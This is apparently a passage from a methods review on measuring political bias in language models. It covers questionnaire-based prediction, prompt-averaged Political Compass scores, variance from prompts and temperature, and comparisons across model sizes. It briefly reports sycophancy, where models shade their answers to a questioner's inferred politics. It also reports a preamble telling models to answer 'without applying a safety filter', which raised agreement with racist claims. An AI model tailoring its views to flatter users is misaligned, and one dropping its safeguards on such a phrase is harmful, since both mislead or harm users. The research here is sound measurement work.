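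The variability figures understate how much a QM score depends on the prompt, because all fifty paraphrases keep the questions in the same order. The last answer in the standard prompt is always the one about Swiss neutrality. If a model tends to repeat the last answer it has seen, all of its bias scores would shift towards whichever answer was more common on that question, and the paraphrases would not show this. Running each politician in several question orders would help, but would require proportionally more compute.

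Prompt length may also explain OLMo's near-constant "no" answers. The Allen Institute trained the original OLMo 7B on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, and the sixty examples take up more than that. This would fit with the answers no longer being almost all "no" when prompts are shorter.

The base version of OLMo also has an odd published bias score on redistribution. It is −70.3, but a constant "no" should score about −50, because about half of the politicians agreed with the statement. Presumably the average left out many politicians for whom neither "yes" nor "no" was among the ten most probable tokens. The instruction-tuned version said "yes" 66 times out of 1,222. Neither version's scores are good evidence about OLMo's politics or the effect of tuning it.

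### Accuracy and constant answers

The next table gives personalization accuracy and bias scores for the instruction-tuned Llama models. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the politicians' more common answer. The bottom row gives the average absolute value of the bias scores.

| Statement | Majority baseline | Accuracy 8B | Accuracy 70B | Accuracy 405B | Bias 8B | Bias 70B | Bias 405B |
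|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State security | 54.6 | 45.4 | 71.9 | 67.0 | +31.5 | 0.0 | −19.8 |
| Free market | 62.0 | 87.7 | 95.5 | 95.0 | −6.9 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| Redistribution | 52.3 | 91.3 | 88.4 | 93.6 | +3.7 | +4.9 | −0.9 |
| Stay-at-home parenting | 70.1 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 90.2 | −28.9 | −26.5 | +2.2 |
| Digitalization | 88.9 | 15.2 | 88.9 | 88.3 | −73.1 | +0.9 | +6.8 |
| Punishing criminals | 51.1 | 72.4 | 83.9 | 93.1 | −26.4 | −18.8 | −1.9 |
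| Environment | 52.0 | 66.7 | 88.7 | 94.4 | +30.6 | +10.8 | −1.3 |
| Average | 61.6 | 64.1 | 83.9 | 88.8 | 28.7 | 9.4 | 5.0 |

Larger models were more accurate and had lower average bias. The 8B model was only slightly more accurate than a rule that ignores the politician, while the 405B model was right about nearly nine politicians in ten.

As a baseline for the bias scores, a model that gave "yes" a 50% share for every politician on every statement would have an average bias of 11.6 points. Of the three models, only the 405B is clearly better than this. The 70B model is slightly better, at 9.4 points, and the 8B model is much worse because it often gives a high share to the wrong answer. On digitalization, for example, its average prediction was about 16% "yes".

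When a model's accuracy equals the majority baseline exactly, it probably gave every politician the same answer. On stay-at-home parenting, Llama 8B, Llama 70B, GPT-3.5 and the instruction-tuned OLMo all matched the baseline of 70.1%. Their bias scores ranged from −26.5 to −29.9, the lowest possible score on that statement. A constant answer can also look unbiased if most people agree with it. This apparently happened with Llama 70B on digitalization, where its accuracy matched the baseline and its bias score was +0.9.

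GPT-3.5 matched the baseline on five of the seven statements. It predicted "no" on state security, parenting and punishing criminals, and "yes" on the free market and digitalization, so it did not simply prefer one word. It seems to have given its own default answers and largely ignored the politician. Haller and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 not to follow earlier answers too closely, to prevent politically extreme replies and "jailbreaks".

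The researchers also marked which answer to each statement was liberal and which was conservative. GPT-3.5 leaned mostly towards the liberal answers, but the other models showed no consistent direction, so the researchers warned that the bias scores may not reflect political bias in general.

### Before and after instruction tuning

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites an experiment in which Labat and others found survey questions unusable with base models. Questionnaire Modeling (QM) produces scores for base models, but these are hard to compare with the scores of instruction-tuned models.

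Tuning raised Llama 70B's accuracy from 54.5% to 83.9% but barely changed its average bias, which was 9.2 points before tuning and 9.4 after. The base version's bias score was low because its predictions stayed near the middle. Its predicted share for "yes" averaged about 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 points, compared with 41 after tuning. This also helps explain why base models' predictions varied so little across paraphrases, by 4.6 points at 8B and 4.3 at 70B.

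At 8B, instruction tuning raised accuracy from 48.8% to 64.1% but also raised the average bias from 12.8 to 28.7 points. The tuned model was more decisive, so each mistake added more to the bias.

Before tuning, both models had a strange pattern of accuracy.

| Statement | Majority baseline | 8B base | 70B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| State security | 54.6 | 30.8 | 26.5 |
| Stay-at-home parenting | 70.1 | 15.2 | 22.0 |
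| Punishing criminals | 51.1 | 22.4 | 24.1 |
| Redistribution | 52.3 | 77.3 | 82.0 |
| Environment | 52.0 | 81.4 | 77.4 |

The figures for the first three statements are too low to come from guessing or from always giving the same answer. On punishing criminals, always answering "no" would be right 51% of the time, and always answering "yes" 49%. The base models must have told left-wing and right-wing politicians apart and then assigned them the wrong answers.

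One explanation is that the base models were following how often each politician had said "yes". The Swiss questionnaire seems to contain more proposals that appeal to the left, such as longer parental leave, a sugar tax and stricter rules for banks, so left-wing politicians probably say "yes" more often. A model that continues this pattern will predict "yes" for them on every target statement. That prediction is right for redistribution and the environment, where the left agrees, but wrong for the three statements that appeal more to the right. If so, the base models' scores are weak evidence of the models' own politics.

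Haller and colleagues describe the effect of tuning on bias as small or moderate for most statements. That is fair for Llama 70B, but the 8B model's bias score moved by more than 17 points on five of the seven statements. Some scores changed sign. On stay-at-home parenting, the 8B model went from +17.7 to −28.9 and the 70B model from +21.0 to −26.5. The 70B model's predictions had changed from near 50% to a constant "no". Only 30% of the politicians agreed with the statement, so predictions near 50% give a positive score and a constant "no" gives a negative one. The change in sign may therefore not mean that tuning made the 70B model less favourable to stay-at-home parenting.

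The researchers identify state security as the statement on which tuned models remain strongly biased as they get larger, and say that both the 70B and 405B models lean against it. But their table gives the 70B model a score of 0.0, and the 8B model leans in favor. The scores have a variability of 26 to 29 points across paraphrases, so even their direction is uncertain.

### What a low bias score means

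The main objection to QM is that a large model may get a bias score near zero because it predicts each politician's views well, even if it gives a clear opinion when asked directly. The results give this objection some support. Across 56 combinations of model and statement, accuracy correlated with the size of the bias at −0.63, so more accurate models tended to have smaller bias scores. When each statement was tested separately, the correlation was significant only for redistribution, digitalization and the environment, but this test is weak because it uses only eight models per statement.

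Part of this relationship is arithmetic. With $s_i$ as the predicted share of "yes" for politician $i$ and $a_i$ as the real answer,

$$\left|\text{bias score}\right| = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - a_i)\right| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s_i - a_i|$$

The right-hand side is the average gap between the prediction and the real answer. This gap is small for any model that is accurate and confident, so such a model cannot have a large bias score, however it answers direct questions. Llama 405B was right about 95% of the politicians on the free market. If its predictions were close to certain, its bias score on that topic had to be between about −5 and +5.

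A low bias score doesn't always mean that a model predicts accurately, though. On punishing criminals, the base version of Llama 70B was wrong about three politicians in four but still had a bias score of only −2.9, because its predictions were all near the middle. Anyone reporting a QM bias score should therefore also report the accuracy.

On state security, Llama 405B's errors leaned clearly toward "no". It was wrong about 33% of the politicians and had a bias score of −19.8. If its predictions were nearly certain, it wrongly predicted "no" for about 26% of the politicians and "yes" for about 7%. Such a lean would be visible even in a model that made fewer mistakes overall.

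Haller and colleagues reply to the objection that their notion of bias is "explicitly contextual", which makes a model that adapts to its prompt less biased by definition. They question whether a model has a single inherent bias, given how much its answers depend on the prompt. They also argue that low accuracy does not invalidate a bias score, because a model that ignores the respondent can still lean one way, as GPT-3.5 does.

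The reply is consistent, but it leaves a chatbot's default answers unmeasured, and the behaviour it counts as fair is one that other researchers regard as a fault. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put 587 political questions to six models, with and without an opening such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". It treats a model that adjusts its answers to the questioner's apparent politics as sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they seem to want to hear.

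The audit also supports part of the reply. If models adjust their answers to whoever they infer is asking, even a bare survey question may not reveal an opinion that is independent of context. Direct questions and QM would then measure a model's behaviour in two different situations, and there would be no special reason to treat either result as the model's true opinion.

### Evidence from newer models

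As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full replication of QM on newer models, with bias scores and paraphrases. The closest is the QM-style baseline of Berdoz and colleagues, which used different questions from the same Swiss questionnaire and about four examples per prompt. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, Qwen3 8B 66.1% and Magistral 24B 71.4%. Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same in the original experiment, 64.1%, but this may be a coincidence because the baseline used different questions and far fewer examples.

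Bias scores in QM also call for caution because some sets of opinions may be harder to predict than others, and the resulting errors could show up as bias. Berdoz and colleagues trained models on individual candidates, and these models predicted left-wing candidates better than centrist and right-wing ones. To test whether a left-wing bias in the underlying model was responsible, the researchers reversed every answer, which roughly turns a left-wing candidate into a right-wing one, and trained the models again. If bias were the whole explanation, right-wing candidates should have become about as easy to predict as left-wing ones had been. They did become easier to predict, but not by that much.

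*LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) adds evidence on how newer models use a person's earlier answers. The researchers gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small about 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers to a survey and had them predict the rest. They used two surveys, one of 500 people about automated vehicles and one of 426 people about light electric vehicles. For comparison, they also used a much simpler method, which turns each question and answer into a sentence and picks the answer whose sentence is most similar in meaning to the sentence for an answer the person has already given.

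All three models beat the simple method on automated vehicles. On light electric vehicles, none of them beat it with 20% of the answers, and only Gemini clearly did with 80%. Of these two datasets, only the one on automated vehicles is public, so the models may have seen some of its answers in training. Smartvote's answers are also public, so some of Llama 405B's accuracy could come from having read about Swiss politicians. Some could also come from similarities between the questions. For instance, a politician's answer about setting aside land for biodiversity is a good clue to their answer about environmental protection. The original experiment did not test either possibility.

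Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, measured how much a long list of a person's earlier answers improves a model's predictions, compared with basic facts alone. They had Qwen3 14B predict how people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain answered 15 survey questions about matters such as health, work and savings. One version of the prompt contained seven facts about the person, including age, income and education. The second added the person's other answers, about 175 on average.

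The researchers compared the predicted and real distributions of answers by total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. Adding the earlier answers reduced this distance from 0.42 to 0.28 on average and helped on 12 of the 15 questions. For self-rated health, the distance fell from 0.51 to 0.13. A long questionnaire can therefore give a model a good deal of information about a person, as QM assumes. But the prompts often contained closely related questions, which probably made the answers easier to predict.

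*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues that a simulated respondent is worth using only if it beats simpler predictors on people whose answers those predictors have not seen. By that standard, the results are mixed. Garzón and colleagues also trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, and it predicted individuals' answers better than Qwen did on 11 of the 15 questions. The comparison was unequal because the random forest had learned from other people's answers to the same question and Qwen had not. Still, a similar method might also do well on politicians, whose opinions tend to follow party lines, and Haller and colleagues compared their models only with the majority answer.

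The predicted answers were also more orderly than real ones. In another test, Garzón and colleagues simulated 270 Americans and repeated an earlier analysis of why people save for retirement. Attitudes and financial knowledge explained 85% of the variation in savings among the simulated people, compared with 59% among the real people in the original study. With the longer prompts, the simulation reproduced an interaction between three of the attitudes, but at half its original strength. It reversed the direction of a simpler interaction between willingness to take risks and thinking about the future.

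One question in the European survey had a correct answer. It asked how much €2,000 becomes after two years at 10% interest. When the prompt contained only the seven facts, Qwen gave the correct answer, €2,420, for almost everyone. With the longer prompts, it made some of the mistakes real people make, such as forgetting the interest on the first year's interest, but it was still right far more often than they were and failed to reproduce their "don't know" answers. The model's own answer was clearly interfering with its predictions of other people's answers. Such interference is harder to recognize on a political question, which has no correct answer.

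## Averaging a questionnaire over many prompt variations

QM makes a score more stable by putting sixty answered questions into the prompt, but this also changes what the score measures. A researcher who wants a model's default answers can instead ask the question directly under many prompt variations that should not affect the answer, then average the results.

Averaging over prompt variations can take little extra work. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) gave models each PCT proposition twice, once with the "agree" options first and once with the "disagree" options first, and averaged the token probabilities. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) rewrote each World Values Survey question in 6 to 20 ways and pooled the answers into one distribution. The rewriting mattered because answers sometimes changed with the spelling of "organisation" or the capitalization of "God".

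Debevc and colleagues went much further with the PCT. They tested eight open models from 2025: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) and four of Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion). These models are far weaker than today's leading chatbots, but anyone can run them and read the probability they assign to each answer.

### Sampling the prompts

Each run of the test used one *configuration*, a choice for each feature of the prompt. The features were the language (one of 14), the preamble (none or one of five), the wording of the instruction (one of five), whether the question or the answer options came first, the style of the answer keys (such as capital letters or numbers), and the arrangement of the answer options (one of four). When the model had to play a political persona, the length and wording of the persona description also varied.

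Without a persona, there are 13,440 possible configurations. Debevc and colleagues drew 300 of them by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over the values of each feature, so each language came up about 21 times. They repeated this for every model at three levels of numerical precision, once without a persona and once with each of five personas. Each configuration covers all 62 propositions, so each combination of model, precision and persona setting took 18,600 short prompts, and the whole experiment took about 2.7 million.

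For each proposition, the researchers read the probabilities of the four answer keys, rescaled them to add up to 100%, and calculated the expected score. Using probabilities keeps random token choices out of the result, but as described earlier, a model that is about to refuse still gets a score like any other. With a closed model, a researcher could count written answers instead, as in QM. For a model that answers at random, the standard error of the economic score would be about 0.11 points over 300 configurations.

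The four arrangements of the options deal with label bias. With letters as keys, they look like this.

| Arrangement | First line | Second line | Third line | Fourth line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A. Strongly disagree | B. Disagree | C. Agree | D. Strongly agree |
| Labels reversed | A. Strongly agree | B. Agree | C. Disagree | D. Strongly disagree |
| Keys reversed | D. Strongly disagree | C. Disagree | B. Agree | A. Strongly agree |
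| Both reversed | D. Strongly agree | C. Agree | B. Disagree | A. Strongly disagree |

A model that always answers "A" strongly disagrees in two of the four arrangements and strongly agrees in the other two, as does a model that always picks the first line. Averaged over all four, both score at the centre of the compass. The first two arrangements would be enough to produce this result, and the other two make it possible to distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position.

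Answers that follow the layout still pull the result towards the centre, as in any average over orders. If a model would score −5 on content alone, but 40% of its answers follow the layout, its average will be about −3. Two models with the same opinions can therefore get different scores if one has a stronger label bias.

### The scoring function

Debevc and colleagues could not send millions of answer sheets to the PCT website, so they used their reconstruction of its scoring. On 50 answer sheets they had set aside, the reconstruction's typical error was about 0.003 points on the scale from −10 to +10.

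The reconstruction also settles a small disagreement about whether all 62 propositions affect the scores. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version in which they all do, with 17 affecting the economic score and 45 the social score. Debevc and colleagues found that one has no effect, the proposition that a genuine free market requires restrictions on multinationals. They checked it by hand on the website, and the score stayed the same whichever answer they chose.

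A more serious flaw is that a model can score as authoritarian by giving the same answer to everything. On the economic axis, agreement counts as left-wing for nine propositions and right-wing for nine, so a constant answer cancels out. On the social axis, the split is 31 to 12. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always takes the first option in the standard order scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half.

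The size of that figure makes sense, since a surplus of 19 propositions, each worth about 0.235 points on either side of neutral, comes to roughly 4.5. The sign is doubtful, though. The first option in the standard order is "strongly disagree", and for most of the social propositions agreement counts as authoritarian, including the claims that abortion should always be illegal and that good parents sometimes have to spank their children. Strongly disagreeing with everything should therefore give about −4.4, and strongly agreeing about +4.4.

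Whether positive or negative, the artifact is as large as many published findings. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) gave the PCT to 24 models and found an average social score of −4.19, about what a model would score by rejecting every proposition. The average economic score, −3.69, is better evidence of a political lean because a model can't get it by giving the same answer to every proposition.

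Rearranging the options doesn't help here, so even the averaged social score can mix political content with a general habit of agreeing or disagreeing.

### Two sources of variation

If a model's score changes from run to run, either the model gives varying answers to the same prompt or different prompts lead to different answers. Debevc and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance. If $C$ is the score on one axis and $s$ is a configuration, then

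$$\mathrm{Var}[C] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)\big]}_{\text{response entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

Response entropy (a variance, despite its name) measures how much the score would vary if the model took the test repeatedly with the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Prompt sensitivity measures how much the expected score varies from one prompt to another.

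Suppose a test has one proposition, scored −1 for "agree" and +1 for "disagree". With one prompt, a model agrees 80% of the time, for an expected score of −0.6. With another, it agrees 40% of the time, for an expected score of +0.2. The variances within the two prompts are 0.64 and 0.96, so response entropy is the average of these, 0.80. The two expected scores each lie 0.4 from their average of −0.2, so prompt sensitivity is the square of that distance, 0.16. The total variance is 0.96.

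With the temperature set to zero, which is known as *greedy decoding*, the model always answers "agree" to the first prompt and "disagree" to the second.

| Temperature | Agrees, prompt 1 | Agrees, prompt 2 | Response entropy | Prompt sensitivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At temperature zero, the total variance has hardly changed, but the model's uncertainty now shows up as opposite answers to the two prompts. A researcher who used only the first prompt would miss this, because she would get the same answer every time, and she might call the result perfectly stable.

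Debevc and colleagues found this pattern in their four largest models. As they raised the temperature from 0 to 2, response entropy rose and sensitivity to the prompt fell, while the total stayed roughly constant. Both changes were much larger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models, which already put nearly all their probability on one answer. With greedy decoding, the Qwen models' social scores were more sensitive to the prompt than their economic scores, whereas at temperature 1 the economic scores were more sensitive.

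The researchers chose temperature 1 because, they say, it maximizes the political signal, which they define as the spread between the personas' average scores. But in their own curves this signal falls steadily as the temperature rises, so it must be strongest at zero. Temperature 1 is better described as a compromise that gives up some signal to avoid exaggerating the effect of the prompt.

Greedy decoding has another problem when the model writes free text. Libovický points out that it approximates the single most probable text, which may not be typical of what the model would write. Suppose a model could agree in three different wordings, each with a probability of 20%, or disagree in one wording with a probability of 40%. The most probable text would express disagreement, although the model would agree in 60% of sampled answers.

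### Language and other features of the prompt

Debevc and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of the prompt contributed to the variation. Language had one of the largest effects, often shifting a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. That is about a third to a half of the standard deviation across models in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, which was 1.74 points on the economic axis and 1.63 on the social axis. Changing the language can therefore easily change the ranking of two fairly similar models. The wording of the instruction, the answer keys and the arrangement of the options also had measurable effects. Numerical precision had the smallest effect, at least in the larger models.

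Researchers disagree about what the differences between languages mean. Gurgurov and colleagues gave the PCT to seven open models in 14 languages, with eleven versions of the surrounding request. They found significant differences between languages in every model, and took the size of these differences as a sign of ideological variation. Larger models showed significant differences between more of the 91 pairs of languages, so they suggested that larger models form more finely differentiated ideological representations.

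That last step is weak. In Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from the company Cohere, the number of language pairs with significantly different social scores rose from 28 in the 8B version to 53 in the 32B version. Yet the 32B version's scores for nearly all languages clustered tightly, while the 8B version's spread over several quadrants of the compass. A gap between two languages is easier to detect when each language's score varies less, so a larger model can have a greater number of statistically significant differences even if those differences are smaller.

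Debevc and colleagues interpret the differences as measurement drift. Their main evidence is that a model told to be a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that corner of the compass than to the opposite one in every language. The shifts also did not depend on how widely a language is used, since Slovenian and Persian could move scores about as much as French or German.

Evidence from a questionnaire about work supports the second reading. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had models simulate the same 30 employees in Lithuanian and English, and the average answer to an item moved by 0.26 points on the rating scale, about five times the difference between repeated runs. If language moves answers about a person's job that much, a shift on the PCT may not reflect politics, though it still could. A proper test would require independent translations of each proposition, and several countries that share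 a language, which Debevc and colleagues propose as future work.

### Why a score near the centre does not mean moderate views

The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre of the compass whatever persona the researchers gave it. To find out why, Debevc and colleagues looked at the model's most probable answer to each proposition. *Directional agreement* is the share of these answers that point towards the libertarian left, the direction earlier studies had reported. *Extremeness* is the share that are "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". A model that ignores the content scores 0.50 on directional agreement. For the social axis, the researchers calculated directional agreement separately for propositions where agreeing is libertarian and those where agreeing is authoritarian, then averaged the two, so a model that disagrees with every proposition also scores 0.50.

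The table gives the results without a persona.

| Model | Directional agreement, economic | Directional agreement, social | Extremeness, economic | Extremeness, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
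| Qwen3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Gemma 3 1B gave strong answers to nearly four in five propositions, more than any other model, but these answers pointed left and right equally often and cancelled out. A model with moderate views would mostly choose the two mild options, as Gemma 3 27B did when told to be a centrist. That instruction reduced Gemma 3 27B's extremeness from 0.61 to 0.21 on economics and from 0.57 to 0.26 on social questions. It still leaned the same way on most propositions, with a directional agreement of 0.64 and 0.71 respectively.

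In both families, directional agreement rises with every step up in size, reaching about 0.70. Larger models may hold stronger opinions, or the layout of the question may just affect their answers less. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers follow the layout and split evenly between left and right, while 83% of the rest point left. Its directional agreement is then 0.70. If a larger version stopped following the layout and kept the same opinions, its directional agreement would rise to 0.83. The researchers similarly note that distance from the centre may only reflect a better ability to answer the propositions consistently.

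The personas offer another check on whether a model responds to content, because a model that only followed the layout could not shift its score to match a persona's politics. Gemma 3 12B's economic score was −2.73 without a persona, +6.94 when told to favour laissez-faire economics, and −7.42 when told to be a Marxist.

However, the authoritarian left-wing persona mostly failed. The seven models above 1B parameters moved left on economics, where their average agreement with the requested direction was 0.74, but their agreement on the social axis was only 0.48. Refusals can't explain this, since a search found refusal phrases in fewer than one in a thousand of the models' explanations.

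The problem may lie partly in the questionnaire itself. In one answer, Gemma 3 27B played the role by rejecting a claim of racial superiority in the name of socialist equality. The PCT scores this answer as libertarian, but many authoritarian socialists would have said the same. The social axis combines obedience to the state with racism, religion and traditional morals, so a model can play an authoritarian socialist convincingly and still get a low authoritarian score.

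### Free text and reasoning

Reading the probabilities of four keys is quick, but chatbot users see written answers. Debevc and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the test, in which the model first wrote a reply to the proposition. The researchers then added a phrase such as "Final answer key:" and read the probabilities of the four keys. This version was in English and used 300 configurations for each model and persona. They tested the Qwen models both with and without reasoning mode.

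This second step usually recovered what the model had written. When both the text and the key gave a clear answer, they matched 95% of the time, but only 75% for Gemma 3 1B. The written version took about 670 hours of GPU time, compared with 40 for the much larger direct experiment.

The next table shows the average shifts in points. Negative numbers mean further left or more libertarian.

| Comparison | Economic | Social |
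|---|---|---|
| Free text without reasoning mode, compared with direct scoring | −0.65 | −0.72 |
| Free text with reasoning mode, compared with direct scoring | −1.91 | −1.54 |
| Reasoning mode on, compared with off (Qwen only) | −0.33 | −0.20 |

The first two rows are weak evidence. Direct scoring and free text used separate samples of prompts, and only 12 configurations per model appeared in both. The shifts in the first row could be zero once the researchers allowed for differences between models. The first two rows also suggest that reasoning adds 1.26 points of leftward movement, while the direct comparison in the third row gives 0.33. This may be partly because the first row includes the Gemma models, which had no reasoning mode.

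The third row uses many more matched prompts. Reasoning made the Qwen models' scores steadier across prompts. Social scores varied less with reasoning in all 24 combinations of model and persona, and the variation was typically a little over half of what it was without reasoning. Economic scores varied less in 16 of the 24. Reasoning also moved the average economic score 0.33 points to the left (interval 0.18 to 0.56). The social shift was inconsistent, and Qwen3 8B moved in the authoritarian direction.

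The two modes seem to have different averages, so the narrower spread with reasoning doesn't simply mean a more precise estimate of the same value. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the researchers used each mode's recommended settings, which differ in temperature and in how they limit the choice of tokens.

The leftward shift from direct scoring to free text could have at least two causes. Writing an answer may lead a model to a different position. It may also reduce the share of answers that follow the layout of the options, which would move a left-leaning model further from the centre without changing its opinions. A general tendency to disagree could explain the social shift, but not the economic one, where agreement and disagreement are balanced. Scoring the written answers for directional agreement under each arrangement of the options would help distinguish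 these explanations.

In Tosato and colleagues' personality experiment, by contrast, reasoning made several models' answers more variable. Both results can be right, because that experiment measured individual answers, and shifts in individual answers partly cancel out in a total score.

### A factor analysis of the Political Compass

Another large experiment compared the effect of the prompt with the effects of decoding settings and further training. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, gave the PCT to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B, using ten wordings of the request and two values for each of three decoding settings. The paper uses analysis of variance, which tests whether the average scores of several groups differ by more than chance would explain. Despite its title, it contains no factor analysis in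 the psychometric sense, a method for finding a few hidden traits behind many answers.

The wording of the request significantly affected all four models' economic scores but only Gemma's social score. Temperature had no significant effect on any average. This is compatible with the results of Debevc and colleagues, since temperature can change how much of the variation comes from each source while leaving the average nearly unchanged.

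The software may also have been choosing the most probable text at both temperatures, so that the temperature setting did nothing. When Kamal and colleagues repeated their experiment with another political quiz, 8 Values, Falcon and Mistral each had the same average scores at both temperatures, apart from rounding errors. Random sampling would hardly ever produce that.

The third decoding setting was the number of beams, or how many candidate continuations the software keeps before choosing one. In the text, the researchers report an effect on PCT scores only for Falcon, but their detailed results also show a clear effect on Llama 3's social score. A study that uses beam search should therefore report the number of beams.

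Surprisingly, fine-tuning on neutral text shifted the models' scores about as often as fine-tuning on political text. The researchers fine-tuned each model on eight datasets and collected 2,693 complete tests. Four datasets had political content (such as news articles and political conversations) and four had none (such as film reviews and mathematics problems). Across the 16 pairings of a model and a task, with two scores each, neutral text significantly moved the score in 26 of 32 cases and political text in 24. Learning to summarize scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.28 points, compared with 2.36 for political news.

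Kamal and colleagues argue that reading mathematics would not change a person's politics, so the shifts cast doubt on the test as a measure of bias in models. The conclusion is plausible, though they tested no people. They also did not vary the order of the options, so they cannot rule out that training changed which option the models preferred regardless of content. Averaging over the four arrangements before and after training would show how much of the shift remains.

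### What the average depends on

Averaging can remove a lot of noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* put ten questions about values to twelve models, using 30 versions of the system prompt and, separately, ten random seeds for a single prompt. For each model and question, it added the standard deviation across seeds to the standard deviation across prompts, and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. A result above 1 means a single run is too noisy to tell the model apart from the average model. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, and the highest was 5.56. If the variations were independent, averaging over 30 of them would divide the noise by about 5.5, reducing even the highest value to about 1.

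Some variations, however, shift the answers in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel them out. The 30 prompts were neutral, friendly or combative in tone, and both the friendly and the combative ones tended to move models towards the secular and self-expressive side of a cultural map based on the questions. An average over the three tones will therefore differ from the neutral result, and adding more friendly and combative prompts will move it further away. In the most extreme case, a change of tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries on the map.

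Debevc and colleagues included a similar variation in their sample. One of their preambles told the model to accept the premise of each statement "without applying a safety filter". In the free-text experiment, this preamble raised the social score of every model, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points. The average would rise by 0.06 to 0.31 points if a tenth of the prompts contained it, and by 0.3 to 1.6 points if half did.

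This preamble also probably does not belong among the variations that should not matter. Without a persona, it raised agreement with the claim of racial superiority by 1.32 steps on the four-option scale, and agreement that astrology explains many things by 1.20. Agreeing is a reasonable response to an instruction to accept a premise. The average therefore depends on which prompts the researcher treats as versions of the same question.

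If scores vary between configurations with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 300 configurations has a standard error of about 0.09. This figure describes how well the sample represents the researchers' own list of prompts, and it would be just as small for a badly chosen list.

QM's average also depends on a sample, but it has the advantage that the sample comes from a real population, so anyone can check whether the 192 politicians represent the Swiss parliament. No comparable population of prompts exists unless the researcher collects one from real users. Giving 14 languages equal weight, for example, counts Slovenian as heavily as English. Gurgurov and colleagues found that English prompts tended to produce some of the most left-libertarian scores, so an equally weighted average may place a model closer to the centre than its English-speaking users would find it.

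Averaging also cannot correct a bias that all the prompts share. Debevc and colleagues translated the propositions but did not paraphrase them within a language, so any loaded phrase in the original probably affects every configuration. *Measuring the Machine* paraphrased its questions but still had to choose the answer options, and its models tended to choose "somewhat important" over "moderately important", although nothing in the meaning of the two phrases appears to explain this.

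Since every configuration has its own score, researchers can at least publish the averages for each language, tone and preamble alongside the overall one. A reader who cares about chatbots in French can use the French average, and one who objects to the preamble about safety filters can ignore the results for that preamble. The separate averages would also help reveal a model that scores −4 with half the prompts and +4 with the other half, and so never scores near its overall average of zero.

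## Comparing scores across model sizes, families and training stages

Giving two models the same prompts often doesn't solve these problems, because some models are much more sensitive than others to the format of a question. The same prompts can leave one model's score almost unchanged and pull another's towards the centre.

### What a comparison assumes

Two scores are comparable only if both models gave valid answers to the same questions. Models refuse different questions, so dropping the refusals means each model is scored on a different set of questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compared models' answers to survey questions, kept only the questions that every model had answered. This gives every model the same test, but it probably removes the most sensitive questions, where the models may differ most.

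Neutral answers cause a similar problem. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave a 70-item political quiz to seven commercial models in May 2026. With no persona in the prompt, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose "neutral" 82% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 6% of the time. Qwen's political lean therefore came from about 13 non-neutral answers per run and Gemini's from about 66.

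The two models must also respond to the content of the questions to the same degree. Suppose two models with the same opinion would each agree 30% of the time that the rich are too highly taxed, based on content alone. In 10% of its replies, model A picks the last option regardless of content, and model B does so in 50%.

| | Model A agrees | Model B agrees | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Agree" listed last | 37% | 65% | B is further right |
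| "Disagree" listed last | 27% | 15% | A is further right |
| Average of the two orders | 32% | 40% | B is more moderate |

A researcher who used only one order would find a large difference of opinion where there is none. Averaging across the orders reduces the gap to 8 points.

Psychometricians call the general requirement *measurement invariance*. A test has it if respondents with the same position are equally likely to give each answer to each item, whichever group they belong to. If $\theta$ is the position, $g$ the group and $X$ the answer to an item, then

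$$P(X = x \mid \theta, g) = P(X = x \mid \theta)$$

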